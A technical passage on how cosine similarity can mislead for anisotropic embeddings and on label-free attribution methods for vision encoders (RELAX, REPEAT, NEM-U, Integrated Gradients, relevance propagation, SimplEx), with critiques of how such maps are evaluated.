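Embeddings are anisotropic when they point in some directions much more than others. In one form, all embeddings share a large component and lie in a narrow cone. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding a third coordinate of 10 to both raises their cosine to $100/101 \approx 0.99$. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses this effect to explain why certain outlier patch embeddings have high cosines across different images.

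Cosine similarity can also mislead when a few dimensions hold most of the variation. If one coordinate is 10 for half the inputs and −10 for the rest, and the others are close to zero, every cosine is close to 1 or −1 and depends on little besides that coordinate. Siméoni and colleagues found a few dimensions with exceptionally large values in their 7B-scale models. Removing them after training barely changed performance, so they seem to carry little useful information. The final normalisation layer shrinks them considerably, so cosine is riskier on features taken before that layer.

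In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested when this matters in practice, using 19 similarity measures, 19 text encoders and seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. Parupudi scored each measure by its rank correlation with the labels, and counted an encoder as crowded if the coordinate that varied most held more than 1% of the total variance. Nine encoders exceeded that threshold.

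Cosine averaged 0.602 on the ten well-spread encoders, and the best alternative improved on it by only 0.001. On the crowded ones, cosine averaged 0.324 and the best alternative added 0.055. A rank measure gave most of that gain. It correlates the order of the coordinates in one vector with their order in the other, so the largest coordinate counts only as the top rank, however large it is.

GPT-2 was the extreme case. A single coordinate held 41% of its variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

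To test the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance. Cosine's score on the crowded encoders rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives lost 87% of their advantage over it. Removing ten random directions cut that advantage by only 10%. On well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, presumably because they carried useful information.

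These results also limit the case for cosine training. E5-Mistral's representations were crowded together even though its developers trained it with a cosine objective, while multilingual BERT's were well spread without such training, so the geometry has to be measured for each encoder.

The 0.01 threshold needs adjusting for other encoders. A 64-number embedding such as Google's would exceed it even if every dimension had the same variance, since each would hold $1/64 \approx 0.016$ of the total. In DINOv3's 4,096 dimensions, an even share is about 0.0002. A rotation can also hide a dominant direction by spreading it over many coordinates. Rotation doesn't change the share of variance held by the leading principal component, the direction with the most variance, and this share predicted the gains about as well. Parupudi tested only text encoders, so the size of the effect for images is unknown.

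The split between encoders may explain some conflicting claims about replacements for cosine. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) reports that a measure based on sorted coordinates beat cosine across 11 text embedding models. Parupudi's results don't cover that measure, but they suggest checking how crowded each model's embeddings are before expecting the same gain elsewhere.

### Word frequency in BERT

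Cosine similarity can also be biased for one group of inputs, such as high-frequency words. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) used BERT embeddings to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, counting a cosine above 0.8 as "same". Among the most frequent tenth of examples, people judged 54% of pairs to have the same meaning, but the cosine rule labeled 25% as "same".

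The bias remained after controls for the number of senses a word has and whether it is a noun or a verb. It also appeared in a second dataset, where people had rated similarity from 1 to 10. Embeddings of a frequent word were more scattered across contexts, which can push more of their cosine similarities below any fixed threshold. Adding frequency to a linear model that predicted the human ratings from cosine raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

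The result concerns the hidden layers of a 2018 model not trained for similarity, so the numbers don't transfer to current encoders. An auditor can still run the same kind of test by comparing cosine similarity with human judgements separately for common and rare inputs.

### A better match and a worse answer

*Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) examines a different assumption, that a model works better when a vector is closer to its training target. The paper studies vision-language models that produce a few "latent" vectors between reading an image and answering a question about it. Training pulls each latent towards the embedding of the relevant part of the image, and researchers in this area often treat the cosine between the two as a measure of quality.

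The team trained five variants of a 3-billion-parameter model on the same 438,000 questions. The baseline learned to match one region. The second variant added noise to the latents fed in during training, and the third dropped the matching loss partway through. The fourth and fifth matched a wider region first and then the target, one of them with a free stage in between. Accuracy is measured on V\*Bench, a visual search test with 191 questions. The last two columns give the accuracy of probes trained to predict the correct answer from the latent and from the later state that produces the answer.

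| Variant | Cosine to target | Accuracy | Probe on latent | Probe on answer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2% | 32.5% | 69.1% |
| Added noise | 0.556 | 71.7% | 41.9% | 66.0% |
| Matching loss dropped | 0.464 | 69.6% | 33.0% | 64.9% |
| Two stages | 0.777 | 57.1% | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| Three stages | 0.769 | 57.1% | 34.6% | 48.7% |

The two staged variants had the highest cosine but were 13 points less accurate than the baseline. The correlation between cosine and accuracy was −0.94, mostly because of the gap between the staged variants and the other three. Among those three, accuracy rose slightly with cosine. Results from five variants of one base model are weak evidence that a higher cosine generally lowers accuracy.

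The evidence that the models made little use of the latents is stronger. Always guessing the most common answer would score 37%, and only one probe on the latents did better. Zhang and colleagues also set the latents to zero, added noise to them or swapped in latents from another question. Accuracy never changed by more than 4.2 points, about eight questions, and zeroing the latents improved the three-stage variant. The cosine correctly measured how well the latents matched their targets, but the models mainly used other information to produce their answers. An attribution map of a cosine has the same limit, because it explains a similarity that a later system may not use.

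### Checks before using cosine as a target

A cosine similarity is hard to interpret without knowing the typical value for unrelated inputs. The first step is to compute it for a few thousand random pairs and compare the results with those for pairs that ought to be alike, such as two photographs of one object. In Parupudi's data, random sentence pairs averaged 0.70 with the encoder E5-large and 0.02 with all-mpnet-base, so a cosine of 0.75 is unremarkable for E5-large but very high for all-mpnet-base. The concern is overlap between the values for random and related pairs. A high average for random pairs is not a fault in itself, since E5-large was well spread despite having one.

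To test for a shared component, the user can centre the embeddings by subtracting the average embedding of a large reference set from each one, then check whether the nearest neighbours change. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 10), (−1, 0, 10), (0, 1, 10) and (0, −1, 10) have pairwise cosines of at least 0.98, but after centring, the cosines are 0 or −1. If the user adopts the centred cosine, the explanation target has to include the subtraction, so the map depends on the reference set. Centring cannot remove a dimension that varies strongly, so the variance share is also worth computing.

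Vector length should be checked separately because cosine similarity ignores it. Draganov and colleagues grouped images by embedding length and classified each image by its nearest neighbours. Accuracy rose steadily with length, and people also agreed more about the labels of images with longer embeddings. The direction of a short embedding may therefore be unreliable. The dot product is a poor way to use this information, since it did worse than any other measure on Parupudi's text encoders. Recording length and cosine as separate values, for the original input and its masked copies, avoids mixing them.

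Finally, the user can rank the same pairs by cosine and by the rank measure. Strong disagreement between the two rankings suggests that a few large coordinates dominate the cosine, but it doesn't show that the rank measure is right, because that measure depends on the axes. The rotation in the earlier example changes the rank correlation of (3, 4) and (4, 3) from −1 to +1 but leaves their cosine at 0.96.

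A user can find which coordinates contribute most to a cosine similarity by dividing each vector by its length and multiplying matching coordinates, since these products add up to the cosine. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) applies this to word vectors after centering them, equalising their variance and rotating them to axes that are as independent as possible. "Ultraviolet" and "light" had a cosine of 0.485, of which 0.296 came from one axis whose top words concern the spectrum. A large contribution like this helps explain what two inputs have in common when it is specific to that pair, but explains little when the same coordinate also supplies most of the cosine for random pairs.

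## Computing an explanation for one input

After choosing a similarity score, the user needs a way to distribute it over the parts of the input. Masking methods hide parts of an image and record how the similarity changes, so they need only the embeddings. Gradient and propagation methods trace the score back through the network, which is faster but requires access to its weights. A user can also explain an embedding by pointing to training images instead of pixels.

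### RELAX step by step

RELAX adapts RISE, a masking method for classifiers. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Wickstrøm and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones at random.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 and cut out a 224 by 224 piece at a random position. This gives a mask with values between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, so that pixels fade to black where the mask is close to 0.
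4. Embed the masked image and compute its cosine similarity to the original image's embedding.
5. Repeat with new masks, 3,000 times in their experiments, and average the similarities for each pixel, weighted by the mask's value there.

If $s_n$ is the similarity for mask $n$ and $M_{ij}(n)$ is the mask's value at pixel $(i,j)$, the pixel's score is

$$\bar R_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n\, M_{ij}(n) .$$

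The grid is coarse because dropping pixels independently would leave specks of every object visible. Wickstrøm and colleagues found that such masks fail to explain the embedding.

The made-up beach photograph from earlier shows how the average works. Hiding the sky leaves the cosine similarity at 1, and hiding the dog lowers it to 0.6. Suppose a completely black image also has a similarity of 0.6.

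| Visible | Similarity | Added to dog | Added to sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and sky | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sky only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.5** | **0.4** |

The sky scores 0.4 even though hiding it never changes the similarity, because every pixel's score includes the similarity of the masked images in which it is visible. A RELAX map therefore ranks pixels, but a positive score doesn't mean that a pixel matters.

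A linear model fitted to the same four similarities would give the dog 0.4 and the sky 0. LIME, a popular method for classifiers, fits this kind of model. Wickstrøm and colleagues argue that LIME is hard to apply to encoders because it needs a model's predictions. But Crabbé and van der Schaar include LIME among the methods that their similarity target extends to encoders, since the similarity can replace the prediction.

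The published pseudocode for RELAX divides by the sum of the mask values at each pixel, whereas the formula divides by $N$. Dividing by the sum changes the scores to 1.0 and 0.8 and also removes some noise. If every masked image had a similarity of 0.7, all pixels should tie. The pseudocode would give each of them 0.7, but the formula would give higher scores to those that happened to be left visible more often.

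RELAX needs only embeddings, so it works on any function that turns an image into a vector. Wickstrøm and colleagues applied it to HOG, a hand-designed method from 2005 that describes an image by its edges. For a photograph of a cat on a staircase, the HOG map assigned much of the importance to a cord running along the stairs, while the SimCLR map highlighted the cat.

### The number of masks

Random masks give a slightly different map each time. To keep this sampling error below $t$, except with probability $\delta$, Wickstrøm and colleagues use the same formula that gave the size of a foil:

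$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2} .$$

For an error below 0.01 with 99% probability, this gives $\ln(200)/0.0002$, or about 26,500 masks. With 3,000 masks, the formula only guarantees an error below about 0.03 at the same probability. However, Wickstrøm and colleagues stated in both the preprint and the journal version that 3,000 masks ensure an error below 0.01 with 99% probability. Their formula gives no guarantee for 3,000 masks and an error of 0.01, because the required $\delta$ is above 1.

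Wickstrøm and colleagues measured the actual error on ten images, using the average of ten runs with 10,000 masks each as the reference, and found it far below the bound. They explain that the bound allows for similarities of zero, which hardly ever occur because a mask never hides the whole image. The published maps may well be accurate to about 0.01, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

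As with the foil, encoders whose embeddings have negative coordinates need four times as many samples, here about 106,000 masks. The bound also covers only one pixel at a time. By the same reasoning, keeping all 50,176 pixels within 0.01 at once would take about 80,600 masks, even with non-negative embeddings. A check that takes less computation is to run RELAX twice with different random masks and see whether the features of interest appear in both maps.

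### What the uncertainty estimates measure

RELAX also produces an uncertainty map, which records how much the similarity varies among the masks that show a pixel:

$$\bar U_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (s_n - \bar R_{ij})^2\, M_{ij}(n) .$$

With the rescaled scores of 1.0 and 0.8, the dog has an uncertainty of 0 and the sky 0.02. The rescaling is essential here because the unscaled scores of 0.5 and 0.4 would give uncertainties of 0.125 for the dog and 0.10 for the sky, reversing their order.

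This uncertainty reflects how much the similarity varies between masks, mainly because of what else each mask hides. For example, the masks that show the sky sometimes hide the dog. Drawing more masks measures this variation more precisely but does not reduce it, so the uncertainty is not an error bar. Unimportant pixels tend to have high uncertainty. In a photograph of three elephants, Wickstrøm and colleagues found the lowest uncertainty on the elephant in the foreground.

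U-RELAX is a filtered version that sets a pixel's score to zero if its uncertainty reaches a threshold. The threshold is the image's mean or median uncertainty multiplied by a constant $\gamma$. Wickstrøm and colleagues chose the median with $\gamma=1$, which removes about half the pixels from every map, however clear the original explanation was. In one of their examples, the filter removed a second bird in the background that may have mattered to the encoder.

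Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) argue in *REPEAT* that a user wants to know whether a pixel is certainly important, which differs from knowing its exact score. If scores above 2 count as important, a pixel with a score of 5.6 ± 1.2 is certainly important despite its wide margin. REPEAT therefore runs RELAX ten times with new masks and marks a pixel as important in each run where its score is at least the mean of that run's map. It then averages these marks, weighting each by the pixel's score as a fraction of the highest score in that run. If the result is $p$, the uncertainty is $p(1-p)$.

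The weighting helps to rank the important pixels, but it distorts the uncertainty. A pixel that exceeds the mean in all ten runs, at 80% of the top score each time, has $p=0.8$ and an uncertainty of 0.16, even though the result was the same in every run. If $p$ were only the share of runs in which the pixel exceeded the mean, the uncertainty would be 0.

To limit the cost, REPEAT reduced the number of masks to about 1,000 per run. Similarities on 1,000 photographs fell between 0.5 and 0.84, and the paper used this range to tighten the bound. Its formula needs two corrections. The range should be 0 to 0.84, because the averaged quantity is the similarity times the mask value, which can be zero. The formula should also use the square of the range's width. With both corrections, about 810 masks keep the error below 0.04 with 95% probability, so 1,000 is enough for encoders with similar values.

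The team also wanted some error in each run, to make the ten maps more diverse. The disagreement between runs therefore depends on the number of masks, and with enough masks the runs would agree on nearly every pixel. REPEAT can show whether a pixel's label stays the same under a new draw of masks, but not whether the encoder is reliable for that image.

One experiment tested whether an image's total uncertainty could flag unfamiliar inputs. This measure separated satellite images from everyday photographs almost perfectly for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. It also worked for the convolutional network when the unfamiliar inputs were enlarged pictures of clothing. It failed for the transformer, where the clothing picture had lower uncertainty than the photograph in nearly every pair. The team suspects this happened because the plain black backgrounds were rated unimportant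 with little uncertainty.

### Training a network to draw the mask

RELAX computes each image's explanation from scratch. *Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second network to produce a mask directly. This network has 9 to 10 million parameters and uses features from several layers of the frozen encoder.

Training rewards a mask that hides as much of the image as possible while keeping the embedding close to the original. Let $c_1$ be the cosine between the embeddings of the original and the masked image, and $c_2$ the cosine between the masked image and its inverse, which shows only what the mask hides. The paper's loss for a mask $m$ is then

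$$-(1.5 + c_2)\,c_1 + \|m\|_1 ,$$

where $\|m\|_1$ adds up the mask's values. Møller and colleagues included $c_2$ to discourage half-transparent masks, which leave traces of an object in both the masked image and its inverse. As printed, however, a higher $c_2$ lowers the loss whenever $c_1$ is positive, which is the opposite of that aim. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign.

On one graphics card, NEM-U took 0.002 seconds per image and RELAX took 2.048. These times exclude NEM-U's training, which the user has to repeat for each encoder. If training took an hour, NEM-U would be faster overall only after about 1,760 images.

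Unlike RELAX scores, a NEM-U mask shows a set of pixels that is enough to keep the embedding roughly unchanged. Møller and colleagues warn that the ranking of pixels within the set is less informative. The masks also depend on the images used to train the second network. They were much denser after training on COCO, a dataset whose objects tend to be small, than after training on another collection of photographs. Users can easily check a mask by applying it to the image, embedding the result and computing its cosine similarity with the original embedding.

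### Integrated Gradients on a similarity score

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the similarity along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$, and multiplies the average by the total change in each pixel:

$$b_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_x}{\partial \tilde x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

Here $g_x$ is the similarity to the input's own embedding, which stays fixed throughout.

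For example, suppose a toy encoder multiplies two pixels to produce a one-number embedding. For the input $(2,3)$, the embedding is 6, so the dot-product target is $6\,\tilde x_1 \tilde x_2$. On the path from a black image, the pixels are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for the first pixel is $18\alpha$, which averages 9, and multiplying by the pixel's change of 2 gives a score of 18. The second pixel has an average gradient of 6 and a change of 3, so its score is also 18. The scores add up to 36, the squared length of the embedding.

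In practice, a computer approximates the integral by summing over a limited number of steps. If the scores do not add up to the difference between the image's similarity and the baseline's, the user needs more steps.

With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black doesn't change along the path, so it gets a score of zero even if the encoder relies on a black object. Using a second baseline, such as a blurred copy, can reveal this. The method avoids the zero-gradient problem, but it passes through dimmed or blended images that may be unlike anything in the training data.

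### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the family that includes HiLRP, has a conservation rule that keeps the total constant from layer to layer. If $R_j^{(\ell)}$ is the relevance of activation $j$ in layer $\ell$ and $s$ is the similarity, then

$$\sum_j R_j^{(\ell)} = \sum_i R_i^{(\ell+1)} = s .$$

For a simple layer, each activation receives a share of a unit's relevance in proportion to its contribution. Suppose a unit computes $2a_1 + a_2$ from the activations $a_1=3$ and $a_2=4$. The contributions are 6 and 4, so a relevance of 0.5 splits into 0.3 and 0.2.

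Contributions with opposite signs make the map noisy when they nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 6 and −5 total only 1, so a relevance of 0.5 splits into large opposing values, 3 and −2.5. HiLRP, the method of Nishankar and colleagues, reduces this noise by increasing positive weights by a quarter before calculating the shares. The contributions become 7.5 and −5, and the relevance splits into 1.5 and −1.

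Transformers need extra rules because they multiply activations together and divide by quantities computed from the input. HiLRP treats attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others, as constants, so all the relevance goes through the content those weights combine. It also treats the divisors in normalisation layers as constants. Steps that only rearrange activations pass the relevance on unchanged. The label-free calculation differs from the one for a classifier only in its starting score, and it still takes one forward and one backward pass.

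The rules matter because an incorrect calculation can produce a convincing map. Nishankar and colleagues applied an earlier transformer method, without adding new rules, to five networks that reduce the image's resolution in stages. The relevance reaching the input summed to zero in four of them and to 3.08 times the class score in the fifth. The maps still highlighted the objects, because a map that sums to zero can have a clear peak.

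HiLRP conserves relevance only approximately at the pixel level. On the same five networks, the total pixel relevance ranged from 13% to 77% of the class score, so users should report this fraction with the map. Even exact conservation would not prove that relevance is divided correctly among the pixels, since many different maps have the same total. Using a quarter for the positive weights also affects which pixels stand out, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine this value.

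Some label-free saliency maps don't use a similarity score. *CNN Interpretability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues) decomposes a convolutional network's internal feature maps into their main patterns and combines these into a saliency map. The map shows where the features are strong and structured, but it does not directly measure which pixels keep an embedding near a chosen reference.

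### Cost, access and typical faults

The times below come from Møller and colleagues, who averaged over several encoders on the same graphics card.

| Method | Work for one image | Seconds | Access needed | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX | 3,000 masked images | 2.048 | Embeddings | Unfamiliar masked images |
| REPEAT | About 10,000 masked images | – | Embeddings | Certainty depends on number of masks |
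| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at many steps | 0.072 | Weights | Depends on baseline |
| Relevance propagation | One forward and one backward pass | – | Weights and a rule for each layer type | Relevance lost or inflated unnoticed |
| NEM-U | One pass through two networks | 0.002 | Weights and training images | Depends on its own training data |

Masking may be the only option for an encoder behind an online service, and sending 3,000 requests per image can be expensive. On the user's own computer, two seconds per image is fast enough to audit a hundred images but too slow to explain a video as it plays.

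The main concern with RELAX is still that masked images may be unlike the images the encoder was trained on. Wickstrøm and colleagues tested this by filling the hidden areas with random noise that matched the dataset's average brightness and spread. The maps' object-localization scores changed by at most three percentage points. But noise isn't natural image content either, so the test mainly rules out a problem with overall pixel values.

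The size of the hidden areas also affects the result. When the same team replaced the smooth masks with square blocks of 16 pixels, the top pixel fell on an object more often for an encoder trained with labels (78.0% of images instead of 72.6%) and less often for SimCLR (60.8% instead of 68.7%). A difference between two encoders can therefore depend on the mask. Repeating the comparison with two or three sizes would show whether the difference persists.

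Masking also gives lower scores to content that appears twice. Suppose a photograph shows two similar birds, and the similarity falls from 1 to 0.6 only when both are hidden. Across the four combinations of shown and hidden birds, showing a given bird raises the average similarity by 0.2, half the score a single bird would get. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the representation is unaffected by birds.

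Another approach is to replace the encoder with one that is easier to explain. *Align Once to Explain* (2026) presents ALOE, which converts an existing vision model into a B-cos network. For any one input, a B-cos network's whole calculation reduces to a single linear map, which shows how much each pixel contributed. ALOE trains the new network to match the old one's features, without labels, and needs 100 to 1,000 times less data than training a B-cos network from scratch. The converted networks are competitive with encoders such as DINOv3 on several tasks. This approach suits developers who can deploy the converted model. An auditor of the original model would be explaining a close copy, and a small difference in the features could matter for the inputs under investigation.

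### Explaining an embedding by training examples

A user may learn more from seeing similar images than from a heat map. The simplest approach is to list the training images whose embeddings are nearest to the input's. This requires no labels or gradients, but it treats each neighbour separately, and the list depends on the chosen similarity score.

SimplEx, which Crabbé and others introduced in 2021, rebuilds the embedding as a weighted mix of the embeddings of a reference set. The weights $w_c$ cannot be negative and add up to 1, and the method chooses them to minimise

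$$\Big\| f(x) - \sum_{c} w_c\, f(c) \Big\|^2 .$$

Suppose the input's embedding is $(3,4)$ and the reference images have embeddings $(5,5)$, $(1,3)$ and $(3,2)$. The average of the first two equals the input's embedding, so they each get a weight of 0.5 and the third gets 0. The third is still the nearest by distance, at 2 compared with 2.24 for each of the others, though it is the least similar by cosine. The weighted mix shows which images together account for the input's position, which a list of the images it most resembles may not show.

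If even the best mix is far from the input's embedding, the reference set lacks something that the encoder represents in the input, and the user should not rely on the weights. But a good fit doesn't show that the chosen images shaped the encoder, because SimplEx would work equally well with images that were never in the training set.

Influence methods try to measure that effect on training. They estimate how the loss on a test input would change if developers removed one training example and retrained the model. Retraining for every example is far too expensive, so influence functions approximate the change from gradients at the end of training:

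$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta_*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x^n,\theta_*) .$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $x^n$ is the example to remove, $\theta_*$ are the trained parameters and $H$ is a matrix describing how the average training loss curves around them. A positive value means removal would raise the loss, so the example was helpful. For DINOv3's 6.7 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $4.5\times10^{19}$ entries, too many to compute in full. TracIn avoids this matrix by adding up the products of the two gradients at several points during training, each multiplied by the learning rate. It needs saved copies of the model from those points, which an outside auditor may not have.

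Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that self-supervised training adds another difficulty. An autoencoder's loss depends on both its encoder and its decoder, but the user wants to explain only the encoder. A training image might appear influential because it changed the decoder, which is discarded after training. To avoid this, they choose a loss that needs no labels and take gradients only with respect to the relevant parameters, which here are the encoder's.

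That works when each image has its own loss, as with reconstruction, but it doesn't extend readily to contrastive training. SimCLR's loss for one image depends on the other images in the batch, so removing a photograph also changes the losses of the images it was compared with. An auditor could average over many random batches, but this would take more computation and make the result depend on how those batches were drawn. Even then, the result would be about the loss, and an example can move an embedding without changing the loss much.

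### Comparing pretext tasks on MNIST

A pretext task is the artificial task that an encoder learns from, such as removing noise or filling in missing parts. Crabbé and van der Schaar used both kinds of explanation to compare encoders trained with different pretext tasks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Correlations between encoders were 0.31 to 0.44 for the saliency maps but only 0.06 to 0.12 for the importance scores of training examples.

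The encoders thus relied on partly overlapping pixels but related the digits to largely different training examples. However, the two ranges are not directly comparable. Every MNIST image has a black background, and many attribution methods score those pixels close to zero for any encoder. This can raise the correlation between maps even when the encoders use different strokes, while example scores have no comparable shared region.

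Correlations can also be low when the task is the same, since two encoders trained from different random starting points may disagree. The correlation between two such encoders is the right baseline, and only a clearly lower correlation between tasks would suggest that the task itself is responsible. In related work on larger models, Nishankar and colleagues compared six public vision transformers of the same type and found that the maps varied with the training objective, though they used only 30 images.

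## Testing whether an attribution map is right

Comparing encoders by their attribution maps only makes sense if the maps are right, but there is no correct map to check them against. Researchers instead test whether a map has the properties a correct one should have. For example, hiding the highest-scoring pixels should change the embedding more than hiding other pixels does. Some of these tests can accept a bad map or reject a good one.

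### Removing the highest-scoring pixels

Let $x_{-M}$ be an image whose $M$ highest-scoring pixels have been replaced with baseline values. Crabbé and van der Schaar measured how far this moves the embedding:

$$\| f(x) - f(x_{-M}) \| .$$

They ran the test on an autoencoder for MNIST digits, another for heartbeat recordings, and a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The embedding moved sharply when they removed the first few pixels and more slowly after that. Removing random pixels moved it much less. Integrated Gradients did best on all three models.

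The maps therefore rank pixels better than chance. But random removal is easy to beat, because it spreads the removed pixels across the image and leaves parts of every object visible. A tougher comparison would remove pixels from the centre outwards, whatever the image shows.

Deletion and insertion curves extend this test to the whole ranking. For deletion, Lin and colleagues replaced pixels with a blurred version, starting with the most important, and tracked the probability of a class. A lower area under this curve is better. Suppose an image has four patches and the probability of "dog" goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as the patches are removed. The area is 0.275. If removing them in the reverse order gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the area is 0.725. Insertion starts from the blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher area is better.

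The table gives their results for Integrated Gradients when the image belongs to the same class as the corpus. "Own embedding" means cosine similarity to the image's own embedding. SimSiam is a self-supervised method that, unlike SimCLR, doesn't push the embeddings of different images apart.

| Encoder and data | Curve | Random order | Own embedding | COCOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ImageNet | Insertion | 0.269 | 0.362 | 0.422 |
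| | Deletion | 0.268 | 0.136 | 0.119 |
| SimSiam, CIFAR-10 | Insertion | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.386 |
| | Deletion | 0.329 | 0.249 | 0.230 |
| Supervised network, X-rays | Insertion | 0.624 | 0.631 | 0.807 |
| | Deletion | 0.629 | 0.513 | 0.330 |

COCOA's largest gains were on the X-rays, where the own-embedding target did no better than random on insertion. On CIFAR-10, COCOA's insertion score was slightly lower than the plain target's, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

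The attribution method can matter more than the target. On CIFAR-10, switching from Integrated Gradients to RISE's random masks raised the plain target's insertion score from 0.403 to 0.630. This may be partly because smooth maps restore whole regions at once, which helps a classifier more than restoring scattered pixels.

The comparison also favours COCOA, because its corpus comes from the class whose probability the test measures, while the plain target has no information about that class. When Lin and colleagues chose a corpus from a different class, the plain target's insertion score on CIFAR-10 was 0.061, below the 0.070 for random order, and COCOA's was 0.099. The plain map isn't necessarily wrong, since it wasn't made to show which pixels matter for that class.

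### Circular scores

Lin and colleagues also ran both tests with the contrast score as the measured output. COCOA consistently performed best, which they call "perhaps unsurprising" because the maps explain that same score.

A circular test can detect an error in computing the map, but not a poor choice of similarity. Suppose an encoder's embedding is $(1, b)$, where $b$ is the brightness of the image's top left corner. A RELAX map of the cosine similarity will highlight that corner, and hiding the corner will change the cosine immediately. The map passes the deletion test because it correctly explains the score, but the score is useless for telling dogs from cars.

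The scores in the table avoid this problem by using labels. For the two self-supervised encoders, Lin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings and measured its class probability as they removed pixels. A map can then score well only if the pixels it highlights matter for a distinction that people care about. The X-ray result is less relevant to self-supervised models, because that network was trained with labels and the test used its own final layer.

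Wickstrøm and colleagues also used a classifier to test RELAX, but theirs was a separate network, AlexNet, from 2012. They measured how well pixel scores track the effect of pixels on AlexNet's prediction. For SimCLR, RELAX scored 20.2 and averaged gradients scored 14.8. Using a separate network avoids circularity, but a high score shows only that the highlighted pixels matter to AlexNet, which may use different evidence from SimCLR.

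### When removal barely changes the output

Removal tests also depend on how the model handles damaged images. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) compared networks trained with an ordinary classification loss to networks trained with a contrastive loss, which uses labels to pull images of the same class together. On CIFAR-10, the deletion score of Grad-CAM maps improved from 0.37 to 0.27 with the contrastive loss. They caution that the maps may be no more faithful, because the contrastive networks may just predict more reliably on damaged images. Removal scores are therefore safer for comparing two maps of one model than maps of different models.

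Robust vision transformers have the opposite problem, because hiding an important region may hardly change their prediction. Nishankar and colleagues examined faithfulness correlation, which is the correlation between the total attribution score of a hidden set of pixels and the resulting change in output. Across 118 combinations of model and attribution method, the average correlation ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while the scores of individual images had a typical standard deviation of 0.23. They conclude that the measure is indistinguishable from noise.

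That conclusion is slightly too strong, because averages vary less than individual scores. With the 100 images in the main benchmark, the standard error would be about 0.023, so the largest averages may not be due to chance. They are still too small to help much in choosing a method. The result also may not apply to similarity targets, because the test used class scores, and an embedding can move considerably without changing the predicted class.

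As an alternative, Nishankar and colleagues compared maps with Shapley values, the averages that SHAP estimates, for segments of the image. On EfficientViT, a transformer with a simplified form of attention, HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.417 and Grad-CAM's was 0.077. On two other transformers, the gap between the two methods was within the margin of error. Shapley values are a better reference than a single removal order, but computing them still requires hiding parts of the image, so they also depend on how the hidden parts are filled in.

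### Overlap with object outlines

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel falls on an object that people have marked. Wickstrøm and colleagues used it on 1,000 images each from PASCAL VOC and COCO. For SimCLR, RELAX scored 68.7% on PASCAL VOC and 85.2% on COCO, while saliency scored 59.9% and 75.9%. This averaged-gradient version of saliency is a weak baseline, as explained earlier.

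Wickstrøm and colleagues did not report how often the centre of the image would have been a hit. In the 2016 paper, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, slightly above RELAX's result. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2016 paper required a hit on a named category and allowed a 15-pixel margin, whereas the RELAX evaluation merged all the objects in an image into one target. Merging can make a hit much easier, especially on COCO, where many images contain several kinds of object. Under the 2016 rules, the centre scored only 27.7% on COCO. RELAX may well beat the centre under its own rules, but the published scores don't establish this.

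Nishankar and colleagues included such a control, placing the same blob of importance in the middle of the frame for every image. On ImageNet-S, where objects tend to be large and central, the blob got the maximum score in the pointing game and beat every real method on two other measures of overlap. The faulty relevance maps described earlier also did well. The four whose relevance summed to zero scored between 0.80 and 0.93, and the one with inflated relevance scored 0.98, compared with 0.96 for HiLRP on the same network.

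Arrighi and colleagues considered their overlap scores too noisy to rank the training methods. For Grad-CAM, the pointing score was 0.84 ± 0.37 with the ordinary loss and 0.67 ± 0.47 with triplet loss, another contrastive method. But these margins match the standard deviation across images that any yes-or-no score with these averages would have. If 84% of images are hits, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.84\times0.16}\approx0.37$, however many images there are. The uncertainty in the average is much smaller for a large test set, so the drop to 0.67 may be real.

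Even with a fair control, overlap tests assume that the model ought to rely on the object. Suppose a chest X-ray encoder relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the image. A correct map would highlight the marker and score badly against an outline of the lungs. A low score can therefore mean either that the map is wrong or that the encoder uses a shortcut, which an auditor may want to find.

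### Patch maps that highlight the background

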